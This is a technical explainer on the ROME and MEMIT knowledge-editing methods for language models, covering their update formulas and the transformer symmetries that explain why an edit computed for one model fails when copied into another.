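# Why ROME and MEMIT edits fail to transfer between independently trained language models

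## How ROME and MEMIT write a fact into a model's weights

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) are methods for changing facts in a trained language model without retraining it. Both compute a matrix from the model and the new fact, and add that matrix to some of the model's weights. For example, a model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". After a successful edit, it produces "Rome" instead, even when the prompt is phrased differently, and still produces "Paris" for the location of the Louvre. Researchers at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion published both methods in 2022.

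An edit of this kind is a matrix of numbers. Adding a matrix computed for one model to a separately trained model should fail, even if the two models share a design, learned from the same text and agree on where the Eiffel Tower is. The procedure that computes the matrix works on many models, provided that someone runs it afresh on each. This difference arises from what goes into the matrix.

### Residual stream, MLP layer, seed and basis

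A language model receives a text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token. Almost all such models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one design. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters that served as the main test bed for ROME, has 48 of them. For each token the model keeps a vector, in GPT-2 XL a list of 1,600 numbers, and every layer adds two things to it:

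$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. The attention term $a$ brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP term $m$ depends only on information already at token $i$. Because each layer adds to the vector and never replaces it, researchers call this running sum the residual stream, a view that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

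ROME and MEMIT act on the MLP layer, which has three parts:

$$m = W\,\sigma\big(W_{in}\,\gamma(\cdot)\big)$$

The function $\gamma$ rescales the incoming vector. The input projection $W_{in}$ then expands it, from 1,600 numbers to 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, and the output projection $W$ reduces the result to 1,600 numbers so it can be added to the residual stream. Both methods change only $W$.

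All these weights start at random values determined by a number called the seed, which usually also determines the order of the training texts. Two training runs that differ only in their seed can produce equally good models that both reliably complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" but have quite different weights.

Part of that difference is a difference of basis. The numbers in a vector are coordinates along a set of axes, and a model's basis is the set of axes in which its weights and activations are expressed. The residual stream direction for "is in Paris" may lie mostly along axis 12 in one model and be spread over hundreds of axes in another. In theory the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, and a rotated set would work just as well. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports that some coordinates nevertheless stand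 out in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its steps separately for each coordinate. Either way, nothing in ordinary training makes two runs settle on the same axes.

### The output projection as a memory

ROME and MEMIT treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is in the city of, Paris). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues), which introduced ROME, proposes an account of how a transformer recalls a fact. In this account, by the time the model has processed the last token of the subject's name, the residual stream at that token encodes which thing the name refers to. MLP layers in the middle of the network take this as input and add properties of the thing, such as its location, to the stream. Attention in higher layers then copies the property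 needed to complete the sentence to the final position, where the model makes its prediction.

On this account, $W$ works as a lookup table. The key, $k$, is the vector of 6,400 hidden activations that enters $W$, and the value, $v = Wk$, is the vector of 1,600 numbers that comes out. For the Eiffel Tower, the key is the hidden vector at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", and the value encodes "in Paris" along with much other information.

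It may seem odd that one matrix can hold a table. Suppose the keys had length one and stood at right angles to each other. Then the matrix $W = v_1k_1^T + v_2k_2^T + \dots$ would return exactly $v_1$ when multiplied by $k_1$, since every other term contains a product $k_j^Tk_1$ that is zero. A space of 6,400 dimensions has room for only 6,400 such keys, and a model knows far more things than that, so real keys overlap and retrieval is approximate. The best a matrix can do is to keep the total squared error small. If $K$ has all the keys as its columns and $V$ the matching values, the least-squares solution satisfies

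$$W K K^T = V K^T$$

Engineers have studied linear associative memories like this one since the early 1970s. Nobody trains a language model's $W$ to solve this equation, and Meng and colleagues treat the idea that $W$ acts as such a memory as a hypothesis. ROME began as a test of its prediction that writing one new pair into $W$ should change one fact.

### ROME, step by step

The first thing ROME needs is a layer. Meng and colleagues find one by causal tracing, an experiment with three runs of the model. They took 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and ran each one normally. They ran it again after adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. In the last run they kept the noise but set a single internal vector back to its clean value, to see how much of the lost probability returned.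 At the last token of the subject, restoring the residual stream at layer 15 brought back 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time because single ones had next to no effect. At that same token the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. The MLP effect centred on layers 17 and 18, and the paper edits layer 18. (Whether tracing really picks out the best layer for an edit is open to doubt, and systems for editing several models have to face that question.)

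Next comes the key $k_*$ for the subject. One could feed the model the words "Eiffel Tower" and record the hidden vector at the last token, but attention lets preceding words colour that vector, and the edit should work wherever the name turns up. ROME therefore puts short random texts $x_j$ in front of the subject $s$ and averages:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The model being edited generates these prefixes. The paper's main text gives their number as 50, with 2 to 10 tokens each, but the appendix gives it as 20, half with five tokens and half with ten. Leaving the prefixes out lowered ROME's overall score on the paper's own test from 89.2 to 86.1, and using more of them hardly helped.

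The value $v_*$ is harder, since there is no dictionary in which to look up the vector for "in Rome". ROME searches for it by gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that also trains neural networks. It takes a trial vector $z$, substitutes it for the MLP output at the last subject token, lets the rest of the network run on, and adjusts $z$ to make the following quantity small:

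$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{z}\big[\text{Rome} \mid x_j + p\big] \;+\; D_{KL}\Big(P_{z}[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\Big\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\Big)$$

The first term shrinks as the model assigns more probability to "Rome" after the prompt $p$, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The second term measures how far the model's predictions after another prompt $p'$, "Eiffel Tower is a", have moved from the original ones. Without it, the search might well find a vector that makes the model output "Rome" by representing the tower as something else, such as an Italian football club. The search takes at most 20 steps and changes no weights, but it runs through every layer above the edited one, about thirty of them in GPT-2 XL. The resulting $v_*$ is therefore a vector that those particular layers turn into "Rome".

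ROME also uses a second-moment matrix $C$ to protect the other facts. It computes $C$ by running Wikipedia articles through the model, collecting 100,000 keys at the chosen layer from every kind of token, not just names, and averaging the products $kk^T$. In GPT-2 XL, $C$ has 6,400 rows and 6,400 columns. It records how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in key space.

With these in hand the update has a closed formula. Call the change to the weights $\Delta$. It must turn the old output for the Eiffel Tower's key into the new one, so $(W+\Delta)k_* = v_*$. Very many matrices do that. ROME takes the one that disturbs the outputs for the collected keys least, in total squared error. The standard method for minimising under a constraint, with a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, gives

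$$\Delta\, C = \Lambda\, k_*^T, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \Delta = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

Putting this back into the constraint fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

Meng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that training left $W$ at the least-squares optimum. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) doesn't need that assumption because it frames the problem as this section does, with the aim of preserving existing outputs. So even if the memory picture may be wrong in its details, the formula still changes one output while disturbing the existing ones as little as possible.

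In GPT-2 XL, $\Delta$ has about ten million entries, yet it is a single column of 1,600 numbers multiplied by a single row of 6,400. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank one, hence the method's name. The two factors do different jobs, and one can see this by applying $\Delta$ to the key $k$ of any token whatever:

$$\Delta k = (v_* - Wk_*)\cdot\frac{k_*^TC^{-1}k}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction on the right is a scalar that equals 1 when $k$ is the Eiffel Tower's key and should be near 0 for every other key. The row factor $(C^{-1}k_*)^T$ therefore determines when the edit takes effect. When it does, the edit adds the column factor $v_* - Wk_*$ to the residual stream. This factor is the difference between the value that leads to "Rome" and the value that the model used to return.

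Dividing by $C$ makes the edit depend mostly on the parts of the subject's key that ordinary text uses lightly. Suppose there are only two hidden activations, the tower's key is $(1, 1)$, and ordinary text uses the first coordinate heavily and the second lightly, so that $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a common token with key $(1, 0)$, the fraction is about 0.01, so the edit barely affects it. If ROME ignored $C$ and measured only the overlap with $k_*$, the fraction would be 0.5, and half of the edit would apply to a token unrelated to towers.

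The whole computation takes about two seconds on one graphics card. To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements for editing methods to insert, each with paraphrases and questions about neighbouring subjects. For the Eiffel Tower, these neighbours would include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées, whose keys probably lie close to the tower's. On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in 100.0% of cases and in 96.4% of paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, the true answer remained more likely than the false one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. The row factor therefore separates related subjects such as the tower and the Louvre fairly well, but not perfectly.

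Using inconsistent keys in the formula can ruin an edit. A single ROME edit sometimes reduced a model to repeating one word, and *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced this failure to an error in the released code. The code used the averaged key $k_*$ in some places of the formula and the key of the bare prompt, without prefixes, in others. Both keys were correct measurements of the same subject in the same model, but for some facts mixing them produced an enormous $\Delta$, presumably because the mixed product in the denominator can be close to zero while $k_*^TC^{-1}k_*$ cannot. Using one key throughout, in a version called r-ROME, raised the overall CounterFact score after 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J from 57.5 to 80.2.

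### MEMIT and the objective behind both methods

ROME writes one fact at a time into one layer. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, wanted to write thousands at once. With many new pairs, the demand that each value come out exactly right becomes awkward, so MEMIT relaxes it and minimises one sum of squared errors over the old pairs and the new ones together. Let $K$ now hold the keys of the new facts as columns, and let $R$ hold the residuals, meaning for each fact the desired output minus the current one. The solution is

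$$\Delta = R\,K^T\,(C_0 + KK^T)^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is the second-moment matrix times a weight $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ protects the old facts more and writes the new ones more faintly. The authors set it to 15,000 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters from the open research group EleutherAI.

For a single fact with key $k$ and residual $r$ the formula simplifies to something familiar:

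$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C_0^{-1}k)^T}{1 + k^TC_0^{-1}k}$$

This is ROME's update except for the 1 in the denominator, which makes the edit write slightly less than the full residual because the constraint no longer has to be met exactly. As in ROME, one part of the update determines what to write and another determines when to write it. The columns of $R$ contain what to write, and the factor $K^T(C_0+KK^T)^{-1}$ determines when, while also reducing interference between the new facts.

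MEMIT's other novelty is to share the work among several layers. Causal tracing on GPT-J pointed to the MLP layers from 3 to 8, and MEMIT edits all six. It begins at the top of this range. For each fact it searches by gradient descent for a vector $z$ that, in place of the residual stream at layer 8 and the last subject token, makes the model predict the new object. In practice the authors also cap how far $z$ may stray, at three quarters of the length of the original vector in GPT-J. Then the layers take turns from the bottom up. At layer $l$ the residual for each fact is

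$$r^{l} = \frac{z - h^{L}}{L - l + 1}$$

with $L = 8$ as the last layer of the range. Layer 3 receives a sixth of the gap between where the stream is and where it should be. MEMIT applies that update, runs the model again, and gives layer 4 a fifth of the gap that remains, and so on until layer 8 takes whatever is left. The fresh run at each stage matters, because a change at layer 3 alters the stream that layer 4 receives and with it all the keys there. MEMIT measures those keys anew every time. The update for layer 8 is therefore correct only for a model that already contains the updates for layers 3 to 7.

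Seen from a little further off, the two methods are one. In their unified framework, Gupta and colleagues call the common aim the preservation-memorization objective: keep $\hat W K_0$ close to $WK_0$ for a set of old keys $K_0$, where $\hat W$ is the edited matrix, and make $\hat W$ return the new values for the new keys. ROME imposes the second part as an equation and MEMIT as a penalty. To complete the set they derived EMMET, which imposes the equation on a whole batch of facts:

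$$\Delta = R\,\big(K^TC_0^{-1}K\big)^{-1}K^TC_0^{-1}$$

With one fact in the batch, this formula is exactly ROME's. Spreading the edit over several layers is a separate step, optional with any of the three formulas. When Gupta and colleagues left it out and made single edits to one layer, the overall CounterFact scores for ROME and MEMIT were 89.6 and 89.5 on GPT-2 XL, 92.3 for both on GPT-J, and 91.7 and 90.9 on Meta's Llama-2-7B. An argument about why a ROME edit should or should not transfer therefore also applies to MEMIT, although a MEMIT edit can fail at more layers.

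Which layers those are depends on the model. The settings below come from Gupta and colleagues, who took them over from earlier work.

| Model | Layer that ROME edits | Layers that MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 17 | 13 to 17 |
| GPT-J | 5 | 3 to 8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5 | 4 to 8 |

The ROME paper itself gives layer 18 for GPT-2 XL. The discrepancy may be a matter of whether one counts from zero.

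### From the 2022 results to current use

MEMIT became known for a test that made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, using facts from zsRE, a question-answering benchmark. Afterwards, the model gave the new answer as its top prediction for 96.7% of the facts. ROME, which had to insert the facts one at a time, reached only 21.0%, below the unedited model's 26.4%. It also reduced accuracy on unrelated questions from 27.0% to 0.9%. Some of this damage probably came from the error in ROME's code, which nobody had found yet.

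Newer methods have since surpassed ROME and MEMIT at keeping a model's knowledge up to date. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) replaces the $C_0$ term in MEMIT's formula with a projection that removes every direction in which the keys of preserved facts have appreciable size, so the outputs for those keys hardly change. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, this method made the new answer likelier than the old one in 98.9% of CounterFact cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT and 64.4% for ROME. However, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) found on four models that AlphaEdit's figure had dropped to about half by 5,000 edits.

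The tests have also become harder. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists benchmarks that check whether an edit also changes the facts that follow from it (if the tower is in Rome, which country is it in?) and whether it still works with natural questions and free-form answers. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) let the edited models write out their answers and had another model judge them. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, ROME succeeded on 36% of zsRE facts with one edit at a time and on 1% after a long sequence of edits. A simple system that looks up the new facts in an outside store, without changing the weights, scored 85% and 90%, and it beat every weight-editing method they tried. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026)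 also reports scores near zero for r-ROME on long sequences of edits.

Researchers still use ROME and MEMIT, mostly as baselines and research tools. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) compares its new method with ROME, MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts MEMIT to models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, using the default layer from EasyEdit instead of running causal tracing. EasyEdit is a software library with preset settings for each model it supports.

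The collapse under thousands of edits is mostly irrelevant to transfer, which is easier to study with a single edit that works in its source model. Even then, the success rate depends heavily on the test. It is close to 100% when the test only checks whether "Rome" has become more likely than "Paris", and much lower when the model has to write out the answer. An experiment that copies an edit into another model therefore needs the source model's score on the same test as a baseline.

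### What the update contains

Four things in the Eiffel Tower edit come from outside the model: the subject's name, the prompts, the word "Rome" and a sample of Wikipedia. Everything else in $\Delta$ is a measurement on the model under edit, and apart from the layer number each measurement is a vector or matrix in that model's own basis, so that a change of basis changes $\Delta$ too. MEMIT takes its measurements at every layer it edits, with the search for the target vector done once at the top of the range. For ROME they are:

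- the layer, which causal tracing on this model (or someone's earlier tuning for it) singled out;
- $k_*$, the model's hidden activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over prefixes that the model wrote;
- $C$, the second moments of 100,000 of the model's own keys at that layer;
- $v_*$, the vector that the model's remaining layers turn into "Rome";
- $Wk_*$, the output that the model's old weights gave for the tower.

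## Theory: how an edit changes when a model's basis changes

The simplest case is a pair of models that differ only in their basis. For example, we can rearrange GPT-2 XL's internal coordinates so that every prompt still produces exactly the same probabilities. A ROME edit computed for the original no longer works in the rearranged model, but a few lines of algebra give the edit matrix that does. Moving an edit between two separately trained models is harder, but any attempt has to start from the same formula.

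A symmetry of a model is a change of basis, with matching changes to the weights, that leaves the model's outputs the same for every input. A model's symmetries depend on the nonlinearity in its MLP layers and on how it normalises the residual stream.

### The symmetries of a transformer

Row $j$ of the input projection $W_{in}$ produces hidden activation $j$, and column $j$ of the output projection $W$ determines what that activation adds to the residual stream. Swap two rows of $W_{in}$ and the same two columns of $W$, and the layer computes what it did before. For any reordering, written as a permutation matrix $P$, the rule is

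$$W_{in}\to PW_{in},\qquad W\to WP^T,\qquad k\to Pk$$

Reordering an MLP layer's hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the model computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 hidden units, and the number of equivalent orderings has more than 21,000 digits.

Apart from permutations, few changes to the hidden units can be undone after the nonlinearity. GELU, GPT-2's activation function, turns 1 into 0.84 and −1 into −0.16, so negating the input does not negate the output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) accordingly lists permutations as the only symmetry of the hidden units in a GELU layer.

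Llama, Qwen and many other newer models have gated MLP layers, which use two input projections instead of one:

$$k=\sigma(W_{gate}\,x)\odot(W_{up}\,x)$$

Here $x$ is the normalised input and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The $W_{up}$ branch has no nonlinearity, so we can multiply its $j$-th output by any nonzero number, such as −3, and divide column $j$ of $W$ by the same number without changing the layer's output. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) describes this rescaling as well as the permutations. The keys in a gated layer can therefore change by $T=DP$, a permutation followed by a diagonal matrix $D$ of scale factors. Unlike a permutation, this map can stretch the key space and change the angles between keys.

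Attention layers have symmetries too. *GradMetaNet* (2025) notes that one can apply any invertible matrix to a head's queries and undo it in the head's keys (which are unrelated to ROME's keys). These changes alter neither the residual stream nor the hidden units of any MLP layer, so they don't affect a ROME or MEMIT edit.

All layers share the residual stream, so a change to its axes must be made throughout the network, whereas the hidden units of layer 5 can be reordered without changing layer 6. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal map, meaning a rotation or reflection, which preserves lengths and angles. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, gives the rule for turning the stream from $h$ to $Qh$: multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$ on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by $Q^T$ on the right.

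$$W\to QW,\qquad W_{in}\to W_{in}Q^T$$

The token embeddings write to the residual stream, and the final projection onto the vocabulary reads from it. Because $Q^TQ=I$, the changes to the writing and reading weights cancel each time a layer reads the stream. If transformers had no normalisation, every orthogonal $Q$ would therefore be a symmetry.

### Why normalisation gains restrict the residual stream

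The function $\gamma$ rescales the stream before each layer reads it. In Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 this function is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate $i$ by a learned gain $g_i$. An orthogonal map preserves the vector's length, so applying it before or after the division gives the same result, but the order generally matters for the gains because each one scales a particular axis.

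Write the gains as a diagonal matrix $G$. After the change of basis, the model would have to multiply by $QGQ^T$ to get the same result. It stores only one gain per coordinate, though, so this matrix must be diagonal as well. With two coordinates, gains of 2 and 1, and a rotation by 45 degrees, one gets

$$QGQ^T=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

and the model has nowhere to put the two entries of 0.5. Swapping the axes merely swaps the gains. Reversing an axis leaves them as they were, since the two minus signs cancel. The maps that work are therefore the signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and may reverse the sign of some.

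Sweeney proves that RMSNorm models allow no other orthogonal maps if every pair of coordinates has different gains in at least one normalisation layer. If two coordinates had equal gains in every layer, the model would also allow rotations in their plane. Sweeney looked for such pairs in five public models from the Llama-3.2, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families. Ties within a single layer were common, affecting up to 345 coordinates, but no pair was tied in all layers.

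GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates before it divides. The vector (3, 1) has mean 2, so subtracting the mean gives (1, −1). Flipping the sign of the second coordinate first gives (3, −1), which has mean 1, so subtracting the mean gives (2, −2) instead of the (1, 1) that the symmetry requires. Flipping the signs of single coordinates therefore changes what the model computes. The remaining symmetries of LayerNorm models are permuting the coordinates and flipping all their signs at once.

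These restrictions apply to the model as its developers store it. Multiplying by $G$ and then by $W_{in}$ is the same as multiplying by the single matrix $W_{in}G$, so one can merge the gains into the weights and set every gain to 1. Every orthogonal map then becomes a symmetry, because the gains no longer distinguish one axis from another. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT* and showed how to treat LayerNorm the same way, by merging the subtraction of the mean into the matrices that write to the stream. To compress models, they rotated the stream until its least important directions lay along coordinate axes, then deleted those coordinates. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while the model kept 99% of its performance on standard tasks. Merging the gains changes none of the hidden activations, so the keys for ROME stay the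 same.

| Part of the model | Allowed changes of basis | What changes in an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units, plain MLP with GELU | Permutations, chosen separately for each layer | The key side |
| Hidden units, gated MLP | Permutations and nonzero scale factors, chosen separately for each layer | The key side |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Permutations, and reversal of all signs together | The value side |
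| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Signed permutations | The value side |
| Residual stream, gains merged into weights | All orthogonal maps | The value side |
| Inside an attention head | Invertible maps that cancel within the head | Nothing |

### The transformation law

Let B be a model that someone has made from A by a symmetry. At the layer to be edited, every token's key obeys $k_B=Tk_A$, and all residual vectors turn by $Q$. The MLP output is a residual vector, so B's output has to be $Q$ times A's, which means $W_BTk_A=QW_Ak_A$ for every key. The second-moment matrix is an average of products $kk^T$ and picks up a $T$ on each side. Hence

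$$W_B=QW_AT^{-1},\qquad C_B=TC_AT^T$$

Now run ROME on both models. Causal tracing picks the same layer in each, because it compares probabilities, and the noise it adds to the subject's vectors is equally likely to point in any direction. Given the same random draws, the models write the same prefixes, and the averaged keys differ by $T$ as the single ones do. In the search for the value, substituting $Qz$ in B has the same effect on the predictions as substituting $z$ in A. If $v_*$ is the best value for A, then $Qv_*$ is the best for B. (The search algorithm may not land exactly on it, a point taken up below.) The column factor of the update, the difference between the new value and the old output, then becomes

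$$Qv_*-W_B\,Tk_*=Qv_*-QW_AT^{-1}Tk_*=Q\,(v_*-W_Ak_*)$$

where $v_*$ and $k_*$ are the quantities measured in A. For the row factor one needs

$$C_B^{-1}Tk_*=(TC_AT^T)^{-1}Tk_*=(T^{T})^{-1}C_A^{-1}k_*$$

The denominator of ROME's formula does not change at all, since the factors of $T$ cancel in $(Tk_*)^TC_B^{-1}(Tk_*)=k_*^TC_A^{-1}k_*$. Putting the parts together gives the central result:

$$\Delta_B=Q\,\Delta_A\,T^{-1}$$

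MEMIT obeys the same law. Its residuals turn by $Q$, its matrix of new keys $K$ becomes $TK$, and

$$(TK)^T\big(TC_0T^T+TKK^TT^T\big)^{-1}=K^T\big(C_0+KK^T\big)^{-1}T^{-1}$$

The same argument applies at each layer MEMIT edits. After MEMIT updates layer 3 in both models, the models still compute the same function in different bases, so the keys computed at layer 4 differ by layer 4's own $T$. A six-layer edit to GPT-J involves one $Q$ and six different matrices $T$. Meng and colleagues cap the length of the change to the residual vector, and this cap works the same way in both models because an orthogonal $Q$ preserves lengths. EMMET, the batch version of ROME by Gupta and colleagues, passes the same test by the same cancellation.

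The second-moment matrix $C$ makes the law hold for maps that stretch the key space. If a scale factor makes some activations ten times larger, $C$ grows to match. A method that omitted $C$ and used the plain dot product with $k_*$ would satisfy the law only for orthogonal $T$.

$\Delta$ transforms in the same way as $W$, so the edited weights do too: $W_B+\Delta_B=Q(W_A+\Delta_A)T^{-1}$. The edited B is the edited A in another basis, so it gives the same answer about the Eiffel Tower and makes the same mistakes about the Louvre.

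Sweeney proves that any weight update transforms in the way the weights do, whether it comes from an editing method or from ordinary fine-tuning, because the rule is linear. For ROME and MEMIT there is something further. Run on B, they arrive at $Q\Delta_AT^{-1}$ by themselves, although nobody has told them $Q$ or $T$. The measurements they take on B already contain both. With an edit to A in hand, there are thus three ways to edit B:

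- copy: add $\Delta_A$ to B's weights unchanged;
- transport: find $Q$ and $T$, and add $Q\Delta_AT^{-1}$;
- re-edit: run the editing method afresh on B.

For two models related by a symmetry, transporting and re-editing give the same matrix, and copying gives a different one. The copy acts on a token with key $k_B$ as follows:

$$\Delta_Ak_B=(v_*-W_Ak_*)\cdot\frac{k_*^TC_A^{-1}k_B}{k_*^TC_A^{-1}k_*}$$

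Both parts of A's edit are mismatched with B. The vector in front is in A's residual coordinates, but B's later layers work with vectors transformed by $Q$, so they will generally not turn it into "Rome". The fraction compares a key from B with a key from A, so it is no longer guaranteed to equal 1 for the Eiffel Tower or to be near 0 for everything else.

### A worked example

Three hidden activations and two residual dimensions are enough to see this happen. Let model A have

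$$W_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_A=I,\qquad k_*=(0,\;0.6,\;0.8),\qquad v_*=(1,\;0.6)$$

The old weights return $W_Ak_*=(0,\,0.6)$ for the tower, so the edit has to add $(1,\,0)$. The key has length 1, which makes the denominator 1, and ROME's formula gives

$$\Delta_A=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.6&0.8\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

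Make model B by moving each hidden unit up one place, with the top one going to the bottom, and by turning the residual stream through 90 degrees. The turn sends $(x,\,y)$ to $(-y,\,x)$. That is a swap with one change of sign, a signed permutation, so an RMSNorm model allows it even with its gains in place. In B the tower's key is $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$, the weights are

$$W_B=QW_AT^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

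and the old output is $(-0.6,\,0)$, which is A's $(0,\,0.6)$ after the turn. A correct edit has to add $(0,\,1)$.

Copying $\Delta_A$ into B adds

$$\Delta_A\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.48\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

This is about half the intended length and perpendicular to the intended direction. An unrelated input in B may also have the key $(0,\,0.6,\,0.8)$, in which case the copied edit adds the full vector $(1,\,0)$ for that input.

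The transported matrix is

$$\Delta_B=Q\Delta_AT^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0.6&0.8&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and for the tower it adds exactly $(0,\,1)$. It also adds $(0,\,0.48)$ for the unrelated input. This is no fault of the transport, since $\Delta_A$ does the same to that input in A. Three dimensions are simply too few to keep keys apart.

Correcting only the input or only the output basis does not make the edit work. With $T$ alone, the matrix $\Delta_AT^{-1}$ responds correctly to B's key but adds $(1,\,0)$, which is still at right angles to what B needs. With $Q$ alone, $Q\Delta_A$ adds $(0,\,0.48)$, which is in the right direction but at about half the needed strength. It gets that far only because the two models' keys happen to overlap, which can easily occur in so small a space.

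This example hides another problem because $C$ is the identity. In the earlier case with two activations, $C$ had 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and a common token with key $(1,\,0)$ received about 1% of the edit. Suppose B has the same two hidden units as A, but in swapped order. The tower's key is still $(1,\,1)$, so a copied edit happens to apply in full to the tower. But the common token's key is now $(0,\,1)$, so it receives 99% of the edit. ROME placed the edit in the coordinate that A hardly uses, and B uses that coordinate heavily. A copied edit can therefore damage unrelated text much more than the original did, whether or not it changes the fact.

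### The expected loss at the size of GPT-2 XL

In a real model, chance overlaps are much smaller than 0.48. The squared cosines between a random direction in $n$ dimensions and the $n$ axes add up to 1, so each averages $1/n$, and a typical cosine with any fixed direction is about $1/\sqrt n$. In GPT-2 XL, this is 0.0125 for keys, which have 6,400 entries, and 0.025 for residual vectors, which have 1,600.

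Suppose for the moment that $C$ is the identity and that $T$ and $Q$ send the tower's vectors in random directions. The tower then activates the copied edit at 0.0125 of its full strength, and 0.025 of what the edit adds lies along the direction that moves B towards "Rome". The product is about 0.0003, so the copied edit has roughly a three-thousandth of its intended effect, and it is as likely to push B away from "Rome" as towards it.

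A partly correct map may not help at all. Suppose someone finds the correct order of the residual coordinates in an RMSNorm model but ignores their signs, which are positive or negative at random. Sweeney shows that the cosine between the transferred vector and the correct one then averages zero. For a weight update, the expected squared error is twice the squared size of the update, which is no better than using an unrelated matrix of the same size.

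The figure of 0.0003 is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, because keys are not random directions. Hidden activations have a nonzero average, which shuffling does not change. If the average entry of a key were a third of the entries' standard deviation, the key and its shuffled version would have a cosine of about 0.1, eight times the estimated cosine.

The second-moment matrix pulls both ways. Meng and colleagues compute $C$ without subtracting the mean, so it registers the shared mean activation as a heavily used direction, and dividing by $C$ removes much of that direction from the edit. This lowers the overlap again. But dividing by $C$ also turns the row factor $u=C^{-1}k_*$ away from the key itself. For a $T$ that preserves lengths, the copied edit fires at strength

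$$\frac{\cos(u,\,k_B)}{\cos(u,\,k_*)}$$

where $k_B$ is now the tower's key in B. If $u$ and $k_*$ had a cosine of only 0.1, then a chance overlap of 0.0125 in the numerator would give a strength of 0.125, ten times the simple estimate. Even so, the factor of 0.025 on the residual side would leave the push towards "Rome" at about 0.003 of its intended size.

### Where re-editing departs from the law

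For some methods and some symmetries, a fresh edit of B differs from the transported matrix. AlphaEdit is one such case. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, write its update in the notation of MEMIT as

$$\Delta=R\,K^TP\,\big(KK^TP+I\big)^{-1}$$

Here $P$ is AlphaEdit's projection, not a permutation. According to *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), it equals $I-UU^T$, where the columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors of $C$ with the largest eigenvalues. Both $I$ and $P$ depend on Euclidean lengths and right angles. An orthogonal $T$ preserves both, so the projection in B is $TPT^T$ and the law holds. This includes GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, whose hidden units can only be permuted, because permutations are orthogonal.

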